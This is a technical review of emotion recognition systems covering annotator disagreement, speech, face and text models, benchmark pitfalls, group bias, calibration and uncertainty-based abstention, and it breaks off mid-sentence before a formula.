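Annotators also draw the boundaries between emotions in different places. The GoEmotions data link each answer to an anonymous annotator, so Öhman and colleagues could compare people who had labelled the same comments. On average, one annotator chose 0.24 fewer emotions per comment than the others, and another chose 1.94 more. Even after the researchers allowed for these habits, individual annotators tended to use some similar labels together, such as joy and excitement, and to keep others apart. A comment labelled "annoyance" but not "anger" may simply have gone to people who rarely choose both.

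Missing answers can also look like disagreement. The third Hemingway annotator labelled only 184 passages. This annotator's agreement with one of the others, measured as F1, was 0.08 if blanks count as "no emotion" and 0.39 on the 184 passages alone. The other two annotators also agreed better on those passages, which were probably easier, so the increase can't be attributed to removing the blanks alone. Öhman and Koufakou attributed the blanks to limited engagement with the task, partly because the same annotator had left similar gaps in other work.

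With rating scales, researchers can separate disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about its strength. In the English part of the multilingual BRIGHTER collection, between 5 and 30 people rated each of 5,655 texts from 0 to 3 on six emotions. On the measure that Öhman and colleagues used, disagreement about presence was 0.22 for anger and 0.46 for fear. Disagreement about strength, among people who thought the emotion was present, varied much less between emotions. Averaging the ratings hides which kind of disagreement occurred, because an average of 1 for fear could mean that everyone saw mild fear, or that a third saw severe fear and the rest saw none.

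### Sarcasm, politeness and passive aggression

People often mean something other than what they say, which makes their emotions harder to label. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 scenarios in which a speaker is sarcastic, passive-aggressive, strategically polite or evasive, or gives mixed signals. Fifteen students, three for each type of speech, chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. The researchers also tested seven language models.

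| Type of speech | Fleiss' kappa among students | Average model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 15.2% |
| Passive aggression | 0.22 | 16.0% |
| Strategic politeness | 0.20 | 25.5% |
| Mixed signals | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| Deflection | 0.06 | 21.2% |

All three students agreed on 14% of the scenarios, two of the three agreed on 54%, and all three chose different emotions on 31%. In one scenario, a sibling who should be sharing the chores leaves just before dinner, and the speaker says it's fine and offers to cook again. One student labelled this sadness, another surprise and the third joy. Different students labelled each type of speech, so the differences in kappa between types may partly reflect differences between the students.

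The best model was right 25% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. Chun and colleagues compare this with a human figure of 54%, but that figure measures agreement, not accuracy. It is the share of scenarios on which exactly two of three students agreed. Individual students matched the final label 61% of the time on average, and their own votes had helped to decide it. The models' scores may be too low, because the researchers marked unreadable answers as wrong, and these made up 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. The models tested, which include GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

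The models did worst on sarcasm, where the students agreed most, which suggests that ambiguous labels don't explain all the models' errors. In one scenario, a teammate responds to a lost day of programming with "Well, that went... great," and all three students chose sadness.

### Is disagreement information or error?

Many researchers now regard annotator disagreement as information about the example. The overlap between anger and disgust in the Hemingway passages supports this view, because careless annotators would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern.

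Chun and colleagues make the same case for their scenarios, though their evidence is weaker. When all three students chose different emotions, they still agreed 40% of the time on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. But most of the scenarios were unpleasant, and if 70% of ratings are negative, three random ratings will all be negative 34% of the time. Students who disagreed chose neighbouring emotions on a standard wheel of emotions 31.4% of the time, barely more than the 28.6% expected by chance.

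Other studies suggest that some labels are wrong. In *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021), participants relabelled 800 images from a large collection of faces, and 83% of their votes differed from the original labels. They changed many "contempt" labels to "happy" or "neutral". The researchers had selected difficult images, so the disagreement across the whole collection is probably lower.

*Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) reports that using software to correct individual annotators' labels improved predictions in all six comparisons on the GoEmotions data. But the researchers judged the predictions against the majority label, so software that only moved minority answers towards the majority could have produced the same improvement, even if the minority answers were reasonable.

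*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface. It cites an analysis of data in which people compared chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The proportion could be quite different for emotion labels, which is a reason to check each dataset.

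### How a buyer can tell the difference

A buyer needs each annotator's individual answers, identified by an anonymous number, because the final labels don't show which annotators were careless. The records should also distinguish "no emotion", "can't tell" and a blank answer. In GoEmotions, annotators could tick a box for comments that were too unclear to label. Some never ticked it, while one ticked it for about 12.6% of comments.

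Simple checks can detect some careless answers. Chun and colleagues looked for students who gave the same emotion to more than 80% of scenarios, answered in under three seconds, or chose joy and then rated the feeling as very unpleasant. They flagged 2.6% of the answers and excluded nobody. These checks can't detect someone who takes their time but misunderstands the instructions.

Asking annotators for their reasons is more informative. *EVADE* (2025) describes a method in which annotators explain their labels and a second round of judging checks whether the explanations support them. The method comes from research on whether one sentence follows from another. When two annotators have sound reasons for choosing different emotions, the message is probably ambiguous, but if one of them has misread it, that person's label is an error.

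The buyer can also give a sample of its own recordings to a new panel, with the same instructions and context. If the first panel split 6-2-2 and the second splits in much the same way, the expression is probably ambiguous. If the second panel is unanimous, the first may have included careless annotators. With larger samples, the buyer can use a statistical model, such as the one proposed in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which separates the effects of factors including difficult examples, annotators' biases and situational noise.

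A language model can pick out labels for people to review, though its corrections are also judgements. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) describes a trial in which a language model changed the labels of 31 GoEmotions training examples. The researchers had chosen suspicious examples, so the trial doesn't show how common errors are. They also found that the same label can mean different things in different datasets, so a buyer should read the seller's definition of "fear" before relying on it.

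### What hard labels and label distributions each do better

A label distribution, also called a soft label, records the share of annotators who chose each emotion. It preserves the difference between a 6-2-2 and a 10-0-0 split among ten annotators, which a hard label removes. However, a company can more easily write a rule for responding to a hard label such as "angry" than to a soft label of 60% anger, 20% sadness and 20% neutral.

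The evidence on whether hard labels or distributions of annotators' answers produce better models is mixed. With the Hemingway passages, Öhman and Koufakou found that hard labels could give the highest F1, while models trained on distributions gave probabilities closer to the actual spread of answers. Chou found a clearer advantage for distributions in speech, where they beat hard labels in 17 of 18 comparisons on complete test sets and 14 of 18 on clips with a majority label. Panel size may explain part of the difference. With three annotators, each answer makes up a third of the distribution, so one careless answer changes it a great deal.

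Keeping ambiguous clips in the training data can make a model perform worse on clear ones. In Chou's experiments, models trained on every clip did best in 14 of 18 comparisons on the complete test sets, but in only 7 of 18 on clips where a majority of annotators agreed. A deployer that intends to act only on unmistakable anger should therefore ask for separate results for clear and ambiguous clips.

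Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, propose replacing emotion categories with continuous scales such as valence and arousal. They show that IEMOCAP clips labelled "happy" vary widely in arousal, which the label doesn't capture. But people also disagree when they rate emotions on scales. In Chun and colleagues' study, the consistency of students' ratings was 0.40 for valence and 0.20 for arousal, where 1 would be perfect.

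Label distributions lose information too. Suppose one annotator chooses both fear and anticipation for a passage, a second chooses fear, and a third chooses "no emotion". Two-thirds of the annotators chose fear and one-third chose anticipation. The shares would be the same if two annotators chose only fear and the third chose only anticipation, so they don't show whether one person detected a mixture of emotions or people disagreed about which emotion was present. Öhman and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every annotator's answers alongside whatever summary the developer uses for training.

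## How models turn signals into emotion estimates and where they go wrong

Most current emotion recognition systems start from a large model trained for another purpose. For example, OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, converts sound into vectors (lists of numbers) to produce a transcript, and these vectors also carry information about pitch, pace and tone. Labelled emotional speech is scarce, so researchers reuse these vectors instead of training a large model from scratch.

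### Pretrained models with a classification layer

Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, describe a simple system that estimates emotion from speech. Whisper's encoder, the part that processes sound, converts up to 15 seconds of speech into a sequence of vectors. A small network processes them, averages the results over the clip and computes a score for each emotion. The researchers trained only the small network, which took about 15 hours on a graphics processor.

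A function called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. Suppose the scores are 2 for anger, 1 for sadness and 0 for neutral. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 11.11, which gives 67% anger, 24% sadness and 9% neutral.

The meaning of the 67% depends on the training labels. Feng and colleagues trained their system on the share of annotators who chose each emotion, so the figure is an estimate of the share of listeners who would choose anger, not of the chance that the speaker feels angry.

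A face system finds and crops the face, converts the image into a vector with a pretrained image model, and scores each emotion with a classification layer. For video, developers often add a component that processes the frames in order. A text classifier uses a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa to convert words into vectors. To use one on a phone call, software must first transcribe the speech, so a transcription error can make the emotion estimate wrong.

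### Prompted language models

A multimodal language model accepts sound or pictures as well as text. For speech, an encoder converts the recording into vectors, which the language model processes alongside a written prompt to generate an answer. The developer can change the list of emotions by rewriting the prompt.

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, listed the permitted emotions in the prompt and asked for one label. OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 still gave no usable answer for about 14% to 16% of clips from CMU-MOSEI, a collection of online opinion videos. The paper's accuracy figures exclude these clips, but a deployer would need a rule for handling them.

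A generated emotion label doesn't come with a probability. To get one, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, assigned a letter to each emotion and used the probability that the model gave to each letter. They tested six prompted models on podcast speech. All six matched the listeners' votes less closely than if they had given the same answer every time, based on how common each emotion was.

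Their own system, ASOM, converts a written description of each emotion into one vector and the speech into another, then scores how similar they are. A user can therefore add an emotion by describing it. ASOM answered 20 questions about a clip in 13 milliseconds, while the prompted models took 230 to 545 milliseconds. But ASOM seldom chose emotions that were missing from its training labels, even when it ranked them sensibly.

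### Combining words and tone

The simplest way to combine inputs is to average the outputs of separate models. Suppose a customer says "great" in an angry voice. A text model gives 80% happy and 20% angry, and a voice model gives 30% happy and 70% angry. The average is 55% happy, so the system labels the customer happy.

Other systems combine the vectors before classification, which lets the model learn how words and tone interact. Feng and colleagues joined the speech and text vectors end to end. This raised macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.402. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each emotion, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) combined the inputs at several layers. Combining them only at the end lowered average macro-F1 across four models from 0.421 to 0.396.

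When words and tone conflict, these systems rely on whatever predicted the labels best in training, where the two usually agreed. Prompted models tend to rely on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on recordings of actors saying neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with different emotions. The best accuracy from audio alone was 35%, against 12.5% for random guessing. Bellver-Soler and colleagues found that the prompted model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept 84% of its macro-F1 on podcast speech when it received only the transcript.

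Jing and Laban got mixed results from a more detailed prompt that described the signs of each emotion and explained how to resolve conflicts. When gpt-audio-1.5 was given both audio and a transcript, the prompt raised its accuracy from 87% to 91% on acted sentences but lowered it from 58% to 54% on dialogue from *Friends*. The model was about 60% accurate on that dialogue with the transcript alone, so adding the audio did not help.

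Jing and Laban also measured how far apart the words and tone of each clip were in valence, arousal and dominance (how in control the speaker seems). When the model received audio, larger conflicts were associated with modestly more errors on all three of their datasets. Conventional classifiers they trained on the same measurements did better on conflicting clips from the acted dataset, so a conflict can be a useful clue if a model has learned to use it.

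### Current results on natural speech

Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent contest on natural speech and summarise it in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. The 93 teams had to recognise eight emotions in podcast clips, and the test set contained 400 clips of each.

MEDUSA, a combination of 14 models, won with a macro-F1 of 0.432 and an accuracy of 43%, against 12.5% for random guessing. According to *ABHINAYA* (2025), which describes the fourth-placed system, the organisers' baseline had a macro-F1 of 0.329. The ABHINAYA team reached a macro-F1 of 0.440 after the deadline.

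The test set left out clips on which annotators could not agree. Such clips made up about 19% of the training data, so scores on unselected speech would probably be lower.

Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared several designs on 3,113 other clips from the same podcast collection:

| System | Input | Macro-F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM with a classification layer | Audio | 0.333 | 0.302–0.364 |
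| DeepSER, the design used in MEDUSA | Audio and transcript | 0.400 | 0.369–0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, prompted | Audio | 0.311 | 0.287–0.334 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, further trained on podcast clips | Audio | 0.357 | 0.332–0.382 |
| ASOM | Audio | 0.383 | 0.353–0.412 |
| ASOM, earlier version | Audio and transcript | 0.402 | 0.365–0.440 |

The specialised systems did better than the prompted model, but the best two are too close to rank. ASOM may also have had a small advantage, because the clips came from a set that researchers use to choose between model versions. Neither this comparison nor Jing and Laban's includes OpenAI's newer GPT-Realtime-2, which could do better.

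### Current results on faces

Scores for still pictures of faces are higher. *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) reports 73% accuracy on AffectNet with eight emotions, 84% on RAF-DB and 65% on FER-2013. The RAF-DB and FER-2013 scores are below the best published results. Happiness was the easiest emotion to recognise on every dataset.

Researchers describe these image collections as "in the wild" because the lighting, poses and backgrounds vary, but many of the expressions may be posed. *OpenAHBU* (2026), which introduces a face analysis toolkit, reports that the images in FER-2013 came from web searches for emotion words, and those in another set, ExpW, from searches that combined emotion words with occupations. A search for "angry manager" is likely to return stock photographs of people pretending to be angry. High accuracy on such pictures is weak evidence that a system can recognise irritation in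 someone who is trying to hide it.

The 73% on AffectNet also measures agreement with the dataset's labels, some of which are doubtful, and not with what the people felt.

### Why headline scores mislead

Scripted sentences can make a test very easy. In eNTERFACE'05, the source of Jing and Laban's acted sentences, each sentence was worded to express a particular emotion. A simple classifier given only the words achieved a perfect F1 of 1.00, because the same sentences appeared in its training and test data. The same method scored 0.27 on *Friends* and 0.24 on the online videos. The 91% accuracy of gpt-audio-1.5 on eNTERFACE'05 is therefore weak evidence that it can detect emotion from tone.

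A high share of neutral examples also inflates accuracy. In the Interspeech training data, about 45% of the clips with one of the eight emotion labels are neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would have that accuracy on these clips, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.08. On the balanced test set, its accuracy would fall to 12.5%. A buyer who sees a single accuracy figure should ask how many of the test examples were neutral.

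Overlap between the training and test data is harder to detect. If recordings of the same speaker appear in both, a model can learn that one person's rough voice is usually labelled "angry". The Interspeech organisers kept the speakers separate to prevent this. Clips from the same film can also share actors, costumes and lighting. Even without such overlap, developers who repeatedly use the same test data to choose between models tend to get inflated scores. MEDUSA's macro-F1 was 0.472 on the test data its team had used to select models and 0.432 on the official test.

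Test data can also overlap with a model's earlier training data. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested the model emotion2vec+ on 21 speech collections, and its macro-F1 averaged 0.667, against 0.433 for ASOM. But the developers of emotion2vec+ had already trained it on a benchmark that included 17 of those collections. On the other four, the two systems performed similarly.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

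Testing a system on a dataset that played no part in its training gives a better idea of how it will perform elsewhere. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, trained their system, DAS, on six datasets. One was ESD, in which 20 people read the same set of sentences with different emotions. The researchers then tested DAS on other ESD recordings and on two datasets that were new to it:

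| System | ESD | Emo-Emilia | EmoDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 87% | 51% | 68% |
| HuBERT with a classification layer | 80% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, prompted | 52% | 71% | 88% |

DAS scored 36 percentage points lower on Emo-Emilia than on ESD, and 19 points lower on EmoDB. Differences between the datasets may explain some of this drop, since ESD has five emotions and the others have seven, and EmoDB is in German. But Qwen2.5-Omni did better on both new datasets than on ESD, so they were not harder for every system. DAS probably relied partly on features specific to its training data. Qwen could have scored well because its developers had trained it on these or similar recordings.

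More varied training data can help. Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained ASOM on podcasts and two smaller acted collections, one English and one Italian. Without the acted collections, its average macro-F1 on the 21 unseen datasets fell from 0.440 to 0.362. A deployer should still test a system on its own recordings, because those from a small call centre with poor microphones may not resemble any of the training data.

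### Anger, disgust and other negative emotions

Models often confuse one negative emotion with another. A customer describing mouldy food may be disgusted rather than angry, but both emotions can produce a tense voice and similar complaints.

In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested four models on synthetic speech. They applied the tone of actors' recordings to sentences from Reddit, then asked each model to identify the emotion in the voice and judge whether the words were positive, neutral or negative. When an angry voice spoke negative words, Qwen2-Audio got both answers right for 88% of clips. But it also answered "angry" and "negative" for many other clips, so that pair of answers was correct only 21% of the time. When a disgusted voice spoke negative words, the best model got both answers right for only 5% of clips.

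People found the task difficult too. Three listeners judged 150 of the clips, and their majority answer matched the intended emotion 65% of the time. Disgust was again among the hardest emotions to recognise. A company that only needs to know whether a customer is unhappy would do better to combine the negative emotions into one category.

### Sarcasm and politeness

Sarcasm causes errors when a system relies too heavily on words. In Chen, Ho and colleagues' test, none of the four models gave a correct pair of answers for any clip in which a disgusted voice spoke positive words. The best score was 44% for positive words in an angry voice and 2% for positive words in a sad voice, as when someone says "I am fine" but sounds miserable. GPT-audio-mini's scores are partly due to technical failures, because it could not process about 16% of the clips.

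After further training on similar clips, the three open models got both answers right about 68% of the time, up from between 21% and 32%. On a separate collection of human speech, accuracy on tone rose by only 5.5 points for one model and 1.3 for another, and fell by 3.5 for the third. The training apparently taught the models more about the synthetic clips than about sarcasm in general.

Peng and colleagues created 378 synthetic clips in which tone and words conflict. In one, an employee sadly says, "I love it. Another spreadsheet." In another, a person politely wishes someone they dislike a happy birthday. A classifier built on HuBERT was right on 33% of the clips. DAS was right on 59%, but the researchers chose some of its settings using results on the same clips, so it may do less well on new ones.

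Models also do poorly on television dialogue. Chen, Guo and colleagues tested them on sarcastic lines in which the speaker's tone contradicted the words. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 37% of the time from audio alone and 43% with a transcript. Always choosing the most common emotion would have given 39% accuracy.

### Resting faces

A face at rest can look sad or angry because of its shape, for example if the eyebrows are low or the mouth turns down at the corners. Lines on an older person's forehead may also look like a frown. A single photograph doesn't show whether these features are part of the person's usual appearance. The software that analysed the *Mona Lisa* therefore needed a neutral picture of the sitter, but many current systems classify a face without one.

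To measure how often a system mistakes a neutral face for an emotional one, testers need a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true label received each predicted label. The row for neutral faces shows how many the system labelled angry, sad or contemptuous, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show. Testers should include several pictures of each person's neutral face, since a system that misreads it once will probably repeat the error whenever that person appears.

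### Mixed and changing emotions

Someone leaving a job may be both sad and relieved, but a system that gives one label can report only one emotion. Softmax makes this worse because its scores must add up to 100%, so a higher score for sadness leaves less for relief even if both emotions are strong.

Developers can avoid this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested ASOM this way. For emotions in its training labels, it scored a clip with the emotion higher than one without it about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training data for mixed facial expressions are limited. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) lists two such datasets, RAF-ML and RAF-CE, with fewer than 5,000 images each, while AffectNet has about 404,000 labelled images.

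Larsen and colleagues ran separate text, voice and face models on the same acted conversations. All three models agreed on 4.18% of utterances and gave three different answers on 54%. Three models guessing at random among seven emotions would all agree 2% of the time and all differ 61% of the time. Poor models would therefore produce a similar result, although the researchers regard it as evidence of emotional ambiguity. The models also had slightly different lists of emotions, which could have added to the disagreement.

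Larsen and colleagues also analysed faces frame by frame and found that the predicted emotion often changed during an utterance. The model's uncertainty rose around these changes. A single label for the whole clip would hide them, though a change from fear to relief, for example, could matter more than either emotion alone.

### Noise and covered faces

Background noise can hide the features that a voice model uses, and a raised voice in a noisy room may sound like anger. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) describes a simple test in which researchers added noise to podcast clips at 15 and 5 decibels below the speech. The speech had about 32 times the power of the noise at the first level and about three times at the second. A buyer can run the same test on its own recordings to check whether errors increase evenly across emotions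 or whether the model starts to mislabel other emotions as one in particular, such as anger.

Testers can cover the mouth or eyes in pictures of faces that the system previously classified correctly. A surgical mask hides most of a smile, so it is likely to make happiness, otherwise the easiest emotion to recognise, harder to detect. The type of error matters as well as the score, because a system that confidently labels covered faces as angry is more dangerous than one that gives no label.

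### Unequal errors across groups

The best-known evidence of racial bias comes from a 2018 study, cited by EPIC, in which Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when their smiles were similar. Microsoft's software rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion scores for faces, and Face++ may have changed, so the study shows that such bias can occur but not how large it is in current products.

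Recent benchmarks do little to show whether accuracy differs between groups of speakers. Bellver-Soler, Feng, Chatzichristodoulou and their colleagues all average results over speakers and give no separate figures by race, age, accent or autism. Feng and colleagues note that emotional expression can differ between groups and suggest using information about speakers' age and sex. Chou leaves the study of performance differences by gender, race and age to future research. A macro-F1 of 0.43 could therefore combine good results for some groups with poor results for others.

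Training data can cause higher error rates for some groups than for others. If most of the examples come from young adults, the model has little data from which to learn how anger looks on an older face. An accent can cause errors if the voice model was trained on little speech with that accent, and also if the speech recogniser gets the words wrong. A voice model may also treat a naturally high pitch as a sign of arousal, which could cause more false alarms for women if most of its training speech came from men.

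Annotators can add biases of their own. EPIC cites *Facing Prejudice*, a 2003 study by Hugenberg and Bodenhausen, in which white Americans with more implicit prejudice were quicker to see anger in Black faces. Suppose annotators label 5% of calm white faces and 15% of calm Black faces as angry. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will mistake calm Black people for angry three times as often as calm white people. If the same annotators label the test set, the model will still appear 100% accurate for both groups.

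People differ in how they express emotion. Cowen and colleagues' model of American faces failed on Japanese participants until the researchers adjusted for their fainter expressions. EPIC cites research in which Western and East Asian participants associated different facial expressions with pain and pleasure. An autistic person may express an emotion with less facial movement, or with different movements, that a non-autistic annotator would not recognise. More data may reduce these errors, but a model that applies one standard to everyone may still misclassify people whose expressions differ from the majority's.

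To find such errors, testers should compare false alarms and misses across groups. Labels from biased annotators can hide the problem, so testers should also compare people with similar facial movements, as Rhue did with smiles, or ask people what they felt. Each group must be large enough to give useful results. If a test of 1,000 people includes 20 autistic people, one error changes that group's error rate by five percentage points.

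## How a system can report that it is unsure

The softmax calculation that produces a classifier's scores doesn't ensure that they match its accuracy, so a supervisor who sees a caller's emotion labelled "angry, 90%" can't assume that the software is right about nine such callers in ten. Training can inflate the top score because it rewards the model for moving the labelled emotion's score closer to 100%, and the model can keep doing this on training examples after it has stopped improving on new ones.

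Unfamiliar input makes the problem worse. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested a face model on clean photographs and on copies that were blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged. At the worst level of damage, accuracy fell from 85% to 61%. The model's confidence fell much less, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy reached 27 percentage points.

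### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(the label is correct | confidence = p) = p

Suppose a system labels 100 calls, and testers group them by its confidence:

| Confidence | Calls | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
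| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the calls:

0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.3 × |0.60 − 0.70| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.08

This system's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. Developers often correct such errors with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The highest-scoring emotion stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

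Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. The system above labels 68 calls in 100 correctly. If it reported 68% confidence for every call, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone tell the correct labels from the wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models.

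The result also depends on which labels count as correct. Suppose seven listeners in ten hear anger in a clip. The majority label is "anger", so temperature scaling fitted to majority labels pushes the model's confidence towards 100%, although three listeners in ten would disagree. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset with one such ambiguous group. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, which a seller that tested only against those labels would report as an improvement. But it raised the error against individual annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

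The remedy is easy to apply if the developer has kept each annotator's answers. Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to one randomly chosen annotator's answer per example. On a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the calibration error was 1.5%, compared with 4.3% for majority labels. Using all of the roughly 51 answers per photograph was hardly any better. They did not test emotion data, but the method had a larger effect on a language task where people disagreed more.

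### Abstention

Abstention is a system's refusal to answer, or its handing of the case to a person. A depression screening tool, for instance, may return "undecided". Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the 100 calls above, a company could choose among three rules:

| Minimum confidence for an answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
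|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 32% (32 of 100) |
| 70% | 80% | 27.5% (22 of 80) |
| 90% | 50% | 20% (10 of 50) |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. The right point on the curve depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on how many calls the staff can handle without an answer from the system.

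The curve depends only on how the system ranks its answers. If developers relabelled the 90% group as 80% and the 70% group as 60%, the calibration error would fall to zero and the curve would not change. A buyer therefore needs the calibration error to check whether the percentages match the system's actual accuracy, and the curve to check whether abstaining removes many errors.

### Two reasons for doubt

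A system may be unsure because an expression is ambiguous. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data does not reduce it. A system may also be unsure because the input is unlike anything in its training data, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. If a clear picture could reasonably be read as sad or tired, the system should report both readings. If a hand covers most of the face, it should probably report nothing.

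A single score can't distinguish an ambiguous face from an unfamiliar input, but an ensemble may be able to. An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task. Models that have learned the task well should produce similar scores, even if those scores show that a face is ambiguous. Their training is less useful for an unfamiliar input, so their scores are more likely to differ.

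The calculation uses the same entropy as for annotators' votes, H(p) = −Σ p ln p. If K models give the predictions p₁ to p_K, and p̄ is their average, then:

Total uncertainty = H(p̄)

Aleatoric uncertainty = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_K)] / K

Epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

The aleatoric part is the average doubt within each model, and the epistemic part measures disagreement between models. Suppose four models must choose between anger and sadness:

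| | All four give 50% to each | Two are certain of anger, two of sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% anger, 50% sadness | 50% anger, 50% sadness |
| Total uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.69 | 0 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0 | 0.69 |

The average prediction is identical, but the first face is ambiguous and the second exposes a gap in the models' knowledge.

This interpretation fails if the models share a mistake. If all four have learned from biased labels that low eyebrows mean anger, they will all give anger a high probability for a calm man with low eyebrows, and both uncertainties will be close to zero.

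### Five models and ten votes per face

Inoshita and Ueno tested the method on FERPlus, a collection of small greyscale face images, each with votes from ten annotators across eight emotion categories. They trained five copies of an image model called DINOv2, varying the random starting conditions and the order of the images. The copies' accuracy ranged from 78% to 85%, and their averaged prediction was 86% accurate on 3,563 test images.

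To check the aleatoric part, the researchers compared it with disagreement among annotators, measured as the share who did not vote for the most popular emotion. The rank correlation was 0.66, so each model's predictions tended to be less certain for faces that annotators disagreed about. The epistemic part had a correlation of 0.59, although it should have been much less related to annotators' disagreement.

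To test the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, they damaged the test images with noise, blur, a patch over the centre, altered brightness or pixelation, each at five levels of severity. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. At the highest severity, epistemic uncertainty reached 0.70 on average, compared with 0.66 for an ordinary model's confidence.

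The researchers then combined the two measures in a rule:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold, reject the image and send it to a person.
2. Otherwise, if aleatoric uncertainty is above a second threshold, "defer", which here means reporting that the face is ambiguous.
3. Otherwise, accept the top emotion.

The rule is sensible, but the measures separate the two kinds of doubt poorly. Both rise when an image is damaged, and averaged over all severities they detected damage almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.599 for the epistemic part and 0.587 for the aleatoric part. For faces with a patch over the centre, the ordinary model's confidence detected the damage better than either measure. This matters for deployers whose cameras will record faces partly covered by masks, hands and scarves.

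The researchers also mixed clean and damaged images and set the first threshold to reject 70% of the damaged ones. The rule kept 18% of the ambiguous clean faces, 1.8 times as many as a threshold on ordinary confidence, but rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30%. Ambiguous faces were therefore more likely than damaged ones to end up in the "unfamiliar" category, although the rule is meant to keep ambiguous faces out of it. A version that learned to combine several uncertainty measures did better, but still slightly worse than random rejection.

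The ensemble also gave little warning when the researchers switched to RAF-DB, another collection of faces. Its accuracy fell from about 86% to 71%, but epistemic uncertainty barely distinguished the new images from the old ones (AUROC 0.54). Inoshita and Ueno consider this weak separation desirable because the new images were not very different. Differences in labelling may also explain part of the fall in accuracy. Even so, a deployer would want to know that the error rate had roughly doubled.

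Simpler methods match or beat the ensemble on some tasks. A single model trained on the distribution of votes predicted human disagreement slightly better, with a correlation of 0.67, but it could hardly detect damaged images. A company that only wants fewer errors can use an ordinary model and abstain when its top score is low. This gave a better risk-coverage curve than abstaining when epistemic uncertainty was high, and it needs one model instead of five.

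### Training on vote counts

Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, tried to build human disagreement into a single model. They used DFEW, a set of about 16,000 film clips, each with ten annotator votes among seven expressions. They first tested four existing systems and found that their confidence was fairly accurate when annotators agreed, but that they became increasingly overconfident as disagreement grew. Calibration error reached 0.28 on the clips that divided annotators most.

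A model can learn from the share of votes for each emotion instead of the majority label, but shares alone don't train it to estimate how reliable its prediction is. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict the vote counts. For each clip, the model produces one positive number per emotion, α₁ to α_K. Their total, S, is called the concentration. Each α divided by S is the expected share of votes for that emotion, and a larger S indicates higher confidence that the real shares are close to the expected ones.

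The training method treats the votes as the result of two random steps. Nature first picks the clip's true vote shares from a range centred on the model's prediction, and the range is narrow if S is large. Ten annotators then vote according to those shares. Averaging over all the shares that could have come up gives the Dirichlet-multinomial probability of the votes n₁ to n_K, where N is their total:

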